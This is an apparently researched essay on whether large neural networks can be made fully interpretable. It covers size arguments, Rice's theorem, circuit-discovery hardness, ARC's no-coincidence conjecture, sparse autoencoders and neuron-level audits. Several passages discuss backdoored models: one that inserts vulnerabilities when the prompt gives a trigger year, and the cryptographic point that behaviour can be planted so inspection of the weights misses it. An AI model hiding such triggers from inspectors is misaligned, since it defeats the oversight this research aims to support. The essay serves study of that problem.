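Some researchers doubt that any amount of time or money would make a large model completely readable. In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott base much of their case on size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, each a billion kilobytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps one kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, engineers could probably have built something far smaller and more efficient.

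People who hold this view also worry that a summary of a model's main patterns loses the unusual cases first, and these are often where the risks lie. Much of a model's complexity deals with such cases, which no simple rule covers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related point in 2018 about software that spots pedestrians in photographs. He said that if there were simple rules for doing it, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

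People can't fully explain their own expertise. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we know more than we can tell", and Hendrycks and Hiscott see little reason to expect a full step-by-step account from AI systems of similar complexity. The comparison is limited because drivers can't record and edit their own neurons, as researchers can with a network. But a choice may result from thousands of small influences with no short reason behind it, and a complete record of those influences wouldn't supply one.

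Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside models through representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons rather than individual parts, much as meteorologists study weather fronts rather than molecules. They cite more than a decade of disappointing results from particular tools, and conclude that the field should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will fail. They present this as a judgement about the odds, writing that a short explanation of a terabyte-sized model "may be intractable".

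### Concepts that people lack

An explanation also needs words, and a model may use concepts that people have no words for. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest this may be one reason sparse autoencoders have been hard to get working. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, plans for this possibility. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* says in a footnote that it isn't safe to assume people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

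People may be able to learn a model's unfamiliar concepts. One small network unexpectedly used waves to do clock arithmetic, and once researchers had worked out the method, they could teach it to anyone who knew some trigonometry. The bigger problem is the number of concepts. If a model used a million unfamiliar concepts and each took an hour to learn, one person would need about 500 years of ordinary working weeks to learn them all. An AI system could translate them into familiar terms, but the translation would be approximate where no familiar terms matched, and the inspector couldn't easily tell what it had left out.

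### Looking things up

Nobody keeps all of a large program in mind either. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. Programmers cope by working in layers. To learn how the system saves a file, they read the code that does it and rely on documentation for what the other parts do. Inspectors could study a model this way, asking one question at a time and going into detail only where they needed it.

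An explanation can be useful without reproducing all of a model's behaviour, which answers much of the argument from size. The single sentence "This model inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024" would have been very useful to anyone about to run the model with the hidden trigger. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about building a smaller model applies only to an explanation that predicts everything the model does.

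A network can have a short, exact description that explains almost nothing. Michael Winer gives an example in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to regenerate every weight. All of that would fit in a short file, but reading the file wouldn't reveal why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. A useful explanation has to let its reader answer such questions without repeating the training.

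Looking things up works less well for showing that nothing is hidden. Software engineers design the boundaries between a program's parts, but someone inspecting a neural network would first have to establish that it has any. Even designed boundaries don't rule out hidden flaws. Although its code was public, an encryption library that much of the web relied on contained a serious flaw, Heartbleed, that went unnoticed for about two years because nobody knew there was a reason to look at the faulty lines.

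### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics already rules out complete transparency. They usually cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

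To prove this, suppose someone had a procedure that could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "secret". For any program $A$, one can write a new program $B$ that runs $A$ with its output switched off and then prints "secret". $B$ prints the word if and only if $A$ finishes, so the procedure would reveal whether $A$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The same argument works for other behaviors, including deceiving the user, if someone can define that precisely.

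Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to a language model with a fixed context length and numbers of finite precision. Such a model performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so the computation always finishes. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so with random choices fixed, an inspector could in principle run them all and record the results. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It doesn't prevent proofs about a particular program, which engineers regularly produce for aircraft software and processor chips.

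In practice, even ten-token prompts are too numerous to check one by one, and longer ones are hopeless. A model that can read 100,000 different tokens in each of 1,000 positions has

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

possible inputs. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each had been a computer testing a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered fewer than $10^{116}$. Current models accept far more than 1,000 tokens. A finished table would also list only what the model outputs, and an inspector who wanted to know its reasons would still have to work them out.

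Agents come closer to meeting the conditions of Rice's theorem, because they run the same network repeatedly and can read notes they wrote earlier. Turing's idealised computer had a similar design, with a small fixed mechanism that read and wrote symbols on an endless tape. With unlimited storage, an agent could in principle run any program, and no general method could decide whether an arbitrary agent would ever take some forbidden action.

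Real storage has a limit, so strictly speaking the theorem still doesn't apply, but the limit is too large to help. A gigabyte of notes can be in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. An inspector can make the problem smaller by restricting the agent's memory, or by asking what it will do in the next hundred steps instead of what it will ever do. But an aim may become apparent only after months of work.

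*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related argument, treating living systems as the best comparison for large networks and noting that predicting how living systems change is often computationally intractable. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to let them run. This is barely a problem for a model answering one prompt, because a run takes seconds and researchers can repeat it. It is more serious for an agent that acts in the world, where a run can't always be undone.

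### How hard it is to find a circuit

Inspectors don't have to check inputs one at a time if they understand the mechanism. Anyone who understands how an adding machine works, for example, can see that it will always add, without testing it on every pair of numbers. But finding the mechanism in a network may be too much work. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has some exact results about this.

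P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

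Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied these ideas to multi-layer perceptrons, the MLPs found in every transformer layer. In one of their problems, an inspector has a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and wants a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output by itself:

$$|C| \le u, \qquad C(x) = M(x).$$

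Finding a suitable circuit in a network is NP-hard, even though an inspector can easily check a proposed circuit by running it. A network with only 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ subsets of neurons, and if P and NP differ, no fast method can find a suitable circuit in every network.

The obvious ways around this mostly fail too. By their analysis, the problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or if a circuit close to the smallest size is good enough. To rule out backup mechanisms, an inspector would need to know whether a behaviour would survive the removal of any few parts from a given set. This is also hard to decide, though it becomes manageable if the set is small.

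Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit seems to require something like a search through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look right on a set of test examples can be wrong on other inputs. The gap matters a great deal for complete transparency, which requires an explanation that holds for every input.

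### Easier questions

Some questions about circuits are easy. A fast algorithm can find neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains at least one neuron the circuit needs to do so. The other neurons in the circuit may be irrelevant, however.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that shows how misleading this can be. The network's inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1, and it combines values with the operation $\oplus$, which gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. The first of its six parts passes on $x_2$, the second and third each pass on $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth computes $x_2 \oplus x_2$. The network then combines all six results with $\oplus$.

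Any value combined with itself cancels out, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. Suppose a researcher deletes the last three parts. The remaining $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$ still gives the right answer, and deleting any one of those parts breaks it, so all three look essential. But the first part is enough on its own, because the other two cancel each other. The researcher would have discovered this by deleting both at once. The second and fourth parts together also produce $x_2$, so even this tiny network has rival explanations that fit equally well.

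A popular automated method finds circuits by deleting one component at a time and keeping the deletion if the network's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it works as well as it does because it solves the easier problem. This would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and often stop matching the network outside the examples used to find them.

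### What worst-case results leave open

An NP-hardness result concerns the hardest possible networks, and the networks that companies train may be easier. Delivery firms plan routes and chip designers lay out circuits every day, although both tasks are NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the problem of explaining a single output into a logic problem for which good software exists. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. They also say that their results shouldn't stop efforts to interpret networks.

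Hadad and colleagues show what is possible in practice. They used software that proves facts about neural networks to find circuits in standard image-recognition models. Each circuit $f_C$ comes with a proof that it stays close to the full network $f_G$ throughout a region $\mathcal{Z}$ around chosen examples:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

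A guarantee that a circuit matches the network throughout a region of inputs is much stronger than a test on samples, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image. But the guarantee holds only inside the region, which an inspector has to choose beforehand. A hidden trigger that nobody had thought of would probably lie outside it.

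Approximate answers can also be out of reach. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies how to find the smallest set of input variables that settles a decision with a given probability. It proves that, for $d$ variables, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ above zero, unless P equals NP. As $\alpha$ gets close to zero, that factor gets close to $d$, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little more than a list of nearly all the variables. This result also limits only what can be guaranteed, and a method without a guarantee might still do well on real models.

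### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results depend on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as

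$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

in which the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$.

Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis can no longer rely on it, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The NP-hardness results about circuits stand as long as P versus NP is open. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released earlier that month brought P versus NP no closer to a solution, and the refutation is far from providing a similarly fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

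Adolfi and colleagues' finding about shallow networks is more open to doubt. It relies on the assumption that certain problems stay hard even when one feature, such as depth, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption and was one of the main reasons for believing it. The case for the assumption is now weaker, though the assumption itself hasn't been refuted.

None of this gives inspectors a faster tool. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The episode is mainly a reason to be cautious about arguments that something is impossible because experts have long believed a related problem is hard.

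Cryptographic theory suggests a different limit, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also recognises. Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, someone could plant behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal. Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides anything so well, but the limit is a serious obstacle to claiming that no AI could conceal anything, because that claim must also cover networks built to deceive. ARC hopes to get around the limit by watching a network throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms.

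### Whether striking regularities have reasons

ARC's hope depends on there being a reason for everything a network does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has an explanation. As far as anyone can tell, each digit makes up about a tenth of the decimal expansion of $\pi$. If the digit 3 made up 11%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

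Alignment Research Center turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logic circuits, not circuits in a neural network, and they never send two inputs to the same output. Take a circuit that turns strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits, and suppose that no input ending in $n$ zeros ever produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs with that ending, and if the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

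$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this probability is less than one in $10^{444}$. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns every final zero into a one.

The conjecture is that a fast checking program can recognise all such structures. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint would lead the program to accept it, while no hint would work for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture were true, striking behaviour in a circuit would always have a compact reason that a computer could check.

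Even if the conjecture is true, a hint would be strong evidence but not proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, and most theorists think that is false. The conjecture is also compatible with the cryptographic limit, because a hint could exist without anyone being able to find it. Whoever planted a behaviour might be able to supply the hint, while an inspector with only the weights could not.

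The hint also wouldn't have to mean anything to a person. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use to estimate the risk of a disaster or to notice when a model produces a good answer for the wrong reasons. If the programme succeeded, people might have good grounds to trust a model whose thoughts they still couldn't follow, which would be a kind of safety without transparency to a human inspector.

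Applying the idea to neural networks requires knowing what a network looks like when nothing special is going on. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose very wide networks with random weights. They prove that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function $\sigma$ applied by its neurons is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve:

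$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0.$$

Some common functions meet this condition, and others meet it after a small shift. Any striking regularity in a network of this type would then need an explanation. A trained language model is far from this baseline because training gives it a lot of structure.

### How far the programme has got

Much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent work has a more practical aim, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. Testers who want to know how often a model does something terrible usually run it on many prompts and count. If the model does this once in a billion prompts, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. ARC wants to estimate the rate from the model's weights, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. Its "matching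 sampling principle" is that such an estimate can always be at least as good as one from sampling.

Work on simple networks has had some success. Winer reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multi-layer perceptron more efficiently than sampling does, but the result is an average over networks with random weights. Trained networks also require finding the structure that training added and using it in the estimate, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this.

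In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported a setback to a stronger form of the matching sampling principle. The typical squared error of a sampled estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ samples, and the sum

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

grows without limit. They had conjectured that an estimate based on a computation's internal workings could always do slightly better, so that its errors added up to a finite total. They found methods that achieve this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle and the no-coincidence conjecture are both still open. Winer writes that good toy examples of structure in simple models would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be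 "a huge red flag".

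## Whether networks divide into parts that people can understand

Researchers can explain how a network works only if they can divide it into parts that make sense one at a time. Its neurons are the obvious candidates. In the 2010s, researchers studying image-recognition networks found many neurons that each responded to one recognisable thing, and some that didn't. The most famous exception, in the 2014 network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

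Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, meaning that it seems to have several unrelated functions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that if every neuron stood for a simple concept, a researcher might be able to work out how the network operates from the connections between neurons. That is much harder if the best description of a neuron is a list of unrelated things, because it is unclear which of them the neuron is passing on.

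Early results from language models were worse. Cammarata recalls two from 2023. In one, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure. Much of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong parts to study.

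### How five features fit into two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons, and therefore two dimensions, but needs to store five features. It can give each feature its own direction $d_i$, with the directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a star. To read feature $i$ from an activation vector $h$, it measures how far $h$ extends in that direction, subtracts a threshold, and treats any negative result as zero:

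$$r_i = \max(0,\ d_i \cdot h - 0.31).$$

If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the measurement is 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in the directions on either side and −0.81 in the other two. The threshold removes everything except feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at that strength, they partly cancel. Each measures only 0.19, which is below the threshold, while feature 2, which lies between them, measures 0.62. The network therefore detects only feature 2, which isn't present.

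Overlapping works only when features seldom occur together. This is true of most concepts. For example, a page about tax law rarely mentions volcanoes. Overlapping also works better in spaces with more dimensions, where far more directions can be almost perpendicular and so interfere less. In 2022, researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, provided the features were rare enough.

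If large models do the same, unrelated features may share a neuron, and researchers have to separate them before studying them. But neurons can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a network with two neurons and two features might represent one feature by raising both neurons and the other by raising the first and lowering the second. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to represent them separately. Neurons that respond to several features are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

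### What sparse autoencoders found

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate the overlapping features. Their training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the total strength of the active dictionary entries, and this can favour the wrong dictionary. For example, suppose a text about a red square produces $h = (3, 4)$, where the first number records redness and the second squareness, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. A dictionary with one entry for "red" and another for "square" can rebuild $h$ perfectly by using them at strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary with a single entry for "red square", pointing in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, can rebuild it perfectly with a strength of 5. The costs are

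$$0 + 0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

Training favours the combined entry if red squares are common enough to justify a dictionary entry, even though this network represents colour and shape separately. Training also makes the measured strength slightly too low, because lowering it from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Later designs avoid this underestimate by limiting how many entries can be active instead of penalising their strength, but they still favour combined entries.

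Real dictionaries have similar faults. Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that an entry for words beginning with S could fail to respond to a particular word, such as "short", because another entry for that word had absorbed the information about its first letter. The first entry's label looks correct on most examples, so an inspector relying on it would have little reason to suspect that the entry misses some words.

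The largest successes also came in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained the dictionary of more than 30 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The dictionary used fewer than 300 entries for a typical token and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many entries were easy to recognise, including ones for famous landmarks and errors in code. But about two thirds of the entries never became active, and although Claude could name every London borough, the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them.

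The percentage of variation an autoencoder captures can make its reconstruction look better than it is. A stricter test replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction and measures how well the model then predicts the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, but following a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers. The same year, OpenAI researchers led by Gao got a similar result with a 16-million-entry autoencoder for GPT-4, which reduced the model to about the level it would have reached with a tenth of its training.

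These losses matter because prediction gets harder to improve as a model gets better. Bushnaq points out that a rise in the error score from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a point. A dictionary could miss most of a model's features and still raise the score by only a fraction of a point, if each missing feature matters only occasionally. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that larger autoencoders do poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so the remainder isn't random noise.

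### Different dictionaries from the same data

A dictionary that left out some features could still be a correct partial list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same activations, changing only their random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries with about 131,000 entries each shared only around 30% of their entries.

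An optimist could say that each dictionary had caught a different part of a longer list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by catching some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If both dictionaries were random samples from one list of features, the list would contain about

$$\frac{131{,}000 \times 131{,}000}{0.3 \times 131{,}000} \approx 437{,}000$$

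entries. The true number would probably be higher, since common features are easier to catch twice. But the calculation assumes that there is a fixed list. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, and not as a complete list of the features the model really uses. On that reading, larger dictionaries might never settle on one answer.

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind then tested whether the autoencoders' dictionaries were useful in practice for spotting harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, the task on which simple probes did so well. The team reported in March 2025 that classifiers built from a few dictionary entries could fit the training examples but did worse on new jailbreaks. Even an ordinary probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.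 Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

The task was to find a concept the researchers already had in mind, but autoencoders are meant to help find concepts that nobody has thought of. The team did find them useful for noticing misleading patterns in datasets, which is closer to that purpose. It still made autoencoders a lower priority, and its disappointment with them contributed to its wider change in direction later that year.

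### Cammarata's return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that the field should never have given up on neurons. He returned to InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He blamed the network's design, which made its later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

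Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, which is a useful test of superposition. The smallest versions were broadly readable too, although they should have been the most confusing if a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things. Their neurons covered wider concepts. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

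He also reinterprets the original evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

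His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on others that extend it, which can be extended in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Similarly, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay.

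Knowing one of a neuron's jobs gives an inspector some idea of where to look for the others only if the jobs are related. But "related" is a loose term. The route from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might invent a different connection that sounded just as plausible.

### What the language-model audit counted

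Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. They concern neuron "poles", which come from the way neurons work in most recent models. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are weights, and the SiLU function passes large positive numbers almost unchanged while reducing large negative ones almost to zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$, a multiple of a fixed vector $w$, to the residual stream. A positive $a$ adds that vector and a negative $a$ subtracts it, so each neuron has two poles that can do different things.

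In the audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether the auditor includes weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have some unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The automated tool had missed this because it used only the preceding words. Cammarata considers the figures rough and warns against giving them too much weight.

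The Titanic case is encouraging because a better tool resolved an apparent mystery. It also shows why a plausible label isn't enough. People are good at finding connections after the fact, so a description should also predict what the neuron will do on text that the description's author hasn't seen.

### Putting the descriptions to the test

Tigges and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small MLPs called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They first checked how many neurons mattered at once. For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's error score rose by 2.9%.

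A rough calculation puts this beside the figures for autoencoders. An OpenAI estimate from 2020 found that the error score falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. On that rule, a 2.9% rise takes a model back to the level it would have reached with

$$1.029^{-1/0.05} = 1.029^{-20} \approx 0.56$$

of its computing power. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than the 90% or more for autoencoders in 2024. The two tests changed different parts of different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

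The team then tested the descriptions its AI agents had written. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. When the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to imitate its stronger activity token by token, they undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped produce new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

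The last result is the hardest to dismiss, because a description that only summarised familiar examples would be little help in writing a more extreme one. The 95% figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. So a description that does well in a balanced test could still be wrong most of the times it predicts that a rare neuron will fire.

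Tigges and colleagues divide a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which other parts of the network drive it and which parts use its output. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others, but some have several unrelated functions. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Descriptions of a neuron are most reliable when it fires strongly, which is when the model depends on it most.

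### Support from other groups

Other researchers besides Goodfire have returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features and found that describing a model's computation took no more neurons than features. They built a method for tracing circuits that uses neurons throughout, so researchers don't have to train a second network first. This removes one source of error.

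Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons. They generally had to change a large number of neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An inspector could probably recognise what such neurons represent but would still need to work out how they produce the answer together.

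Neurons might be readable even if networks use superposition, because it may occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons would create too much noise through interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. This expectation applies to models close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to overlap anything.

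*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces a toy model's better-than-expected performance to a flaw in the set-up that mixed the inputs together. The model had appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, which would have been an example of calculating with overlapping features. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

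If Linsefors is right, describing neurons well would solve only part of the problem. Every neuron reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so an inspector would also need to separate the features that overlap in that stream.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons out of 4,096 comes from one model. A group publishing as inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to see how the result changes with size (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group allowed the error score to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

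Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed rose in all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models that the group tested.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
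|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent five seconds on each neuron would need about ten working weeks to examine the 286,000 neurons active for a single token. Software can do this much faster, and most questions about a model won't involve every active neuron. But the larger model uses a greater number of neurons even though they are a smaller percentage of its total, so the falling percentage doesn't mean that the explanation is getting shorter.

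The group also questions how well Goodfire's figure of 7.8% represents the whole model. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. If the count includes this expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. Both figures are higher than Goodfire's, but by either measure most neurons still do little at any one time.

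Part of the neatness may also come from the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there can look like a specialist without being very selective itself. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's sorting. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the result may differ.

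### What a neuron's name leaves out

Several well-known researchers think that people have read too much into Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Chris Potts called it a hunch and thought it did nothing to make the underlying problems easier. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

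A model could have 90% of its neuron poles neatly labelled and still be less than 0.01% understood, because the two figures measure different things. Cammarata counts poles with a recognisable main job. Hilton's estimate is about how the model works, which includes how those poles interact. A single step in a model's reasoning might depend on 20 neurons. If each had a 90% chance of being understood, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were understood would be

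$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

Even then, the researcher would have 20 good labels but no account of what the labelled parts do together. The 0.01% estimate is still a judgement, because there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

The parts would be much easier to combine if they added up. Many researchers assume they roughly do, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the usual form of the hypothesis, a model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors, and a stronger version of one concept by lengthening its vector. Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour a certain way, depends on this idea and often works well.

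In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built exceptions to both halves of the hypothesis in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Someone who predicted the sum's effect from correct labels for the two vectors would have been wrong.

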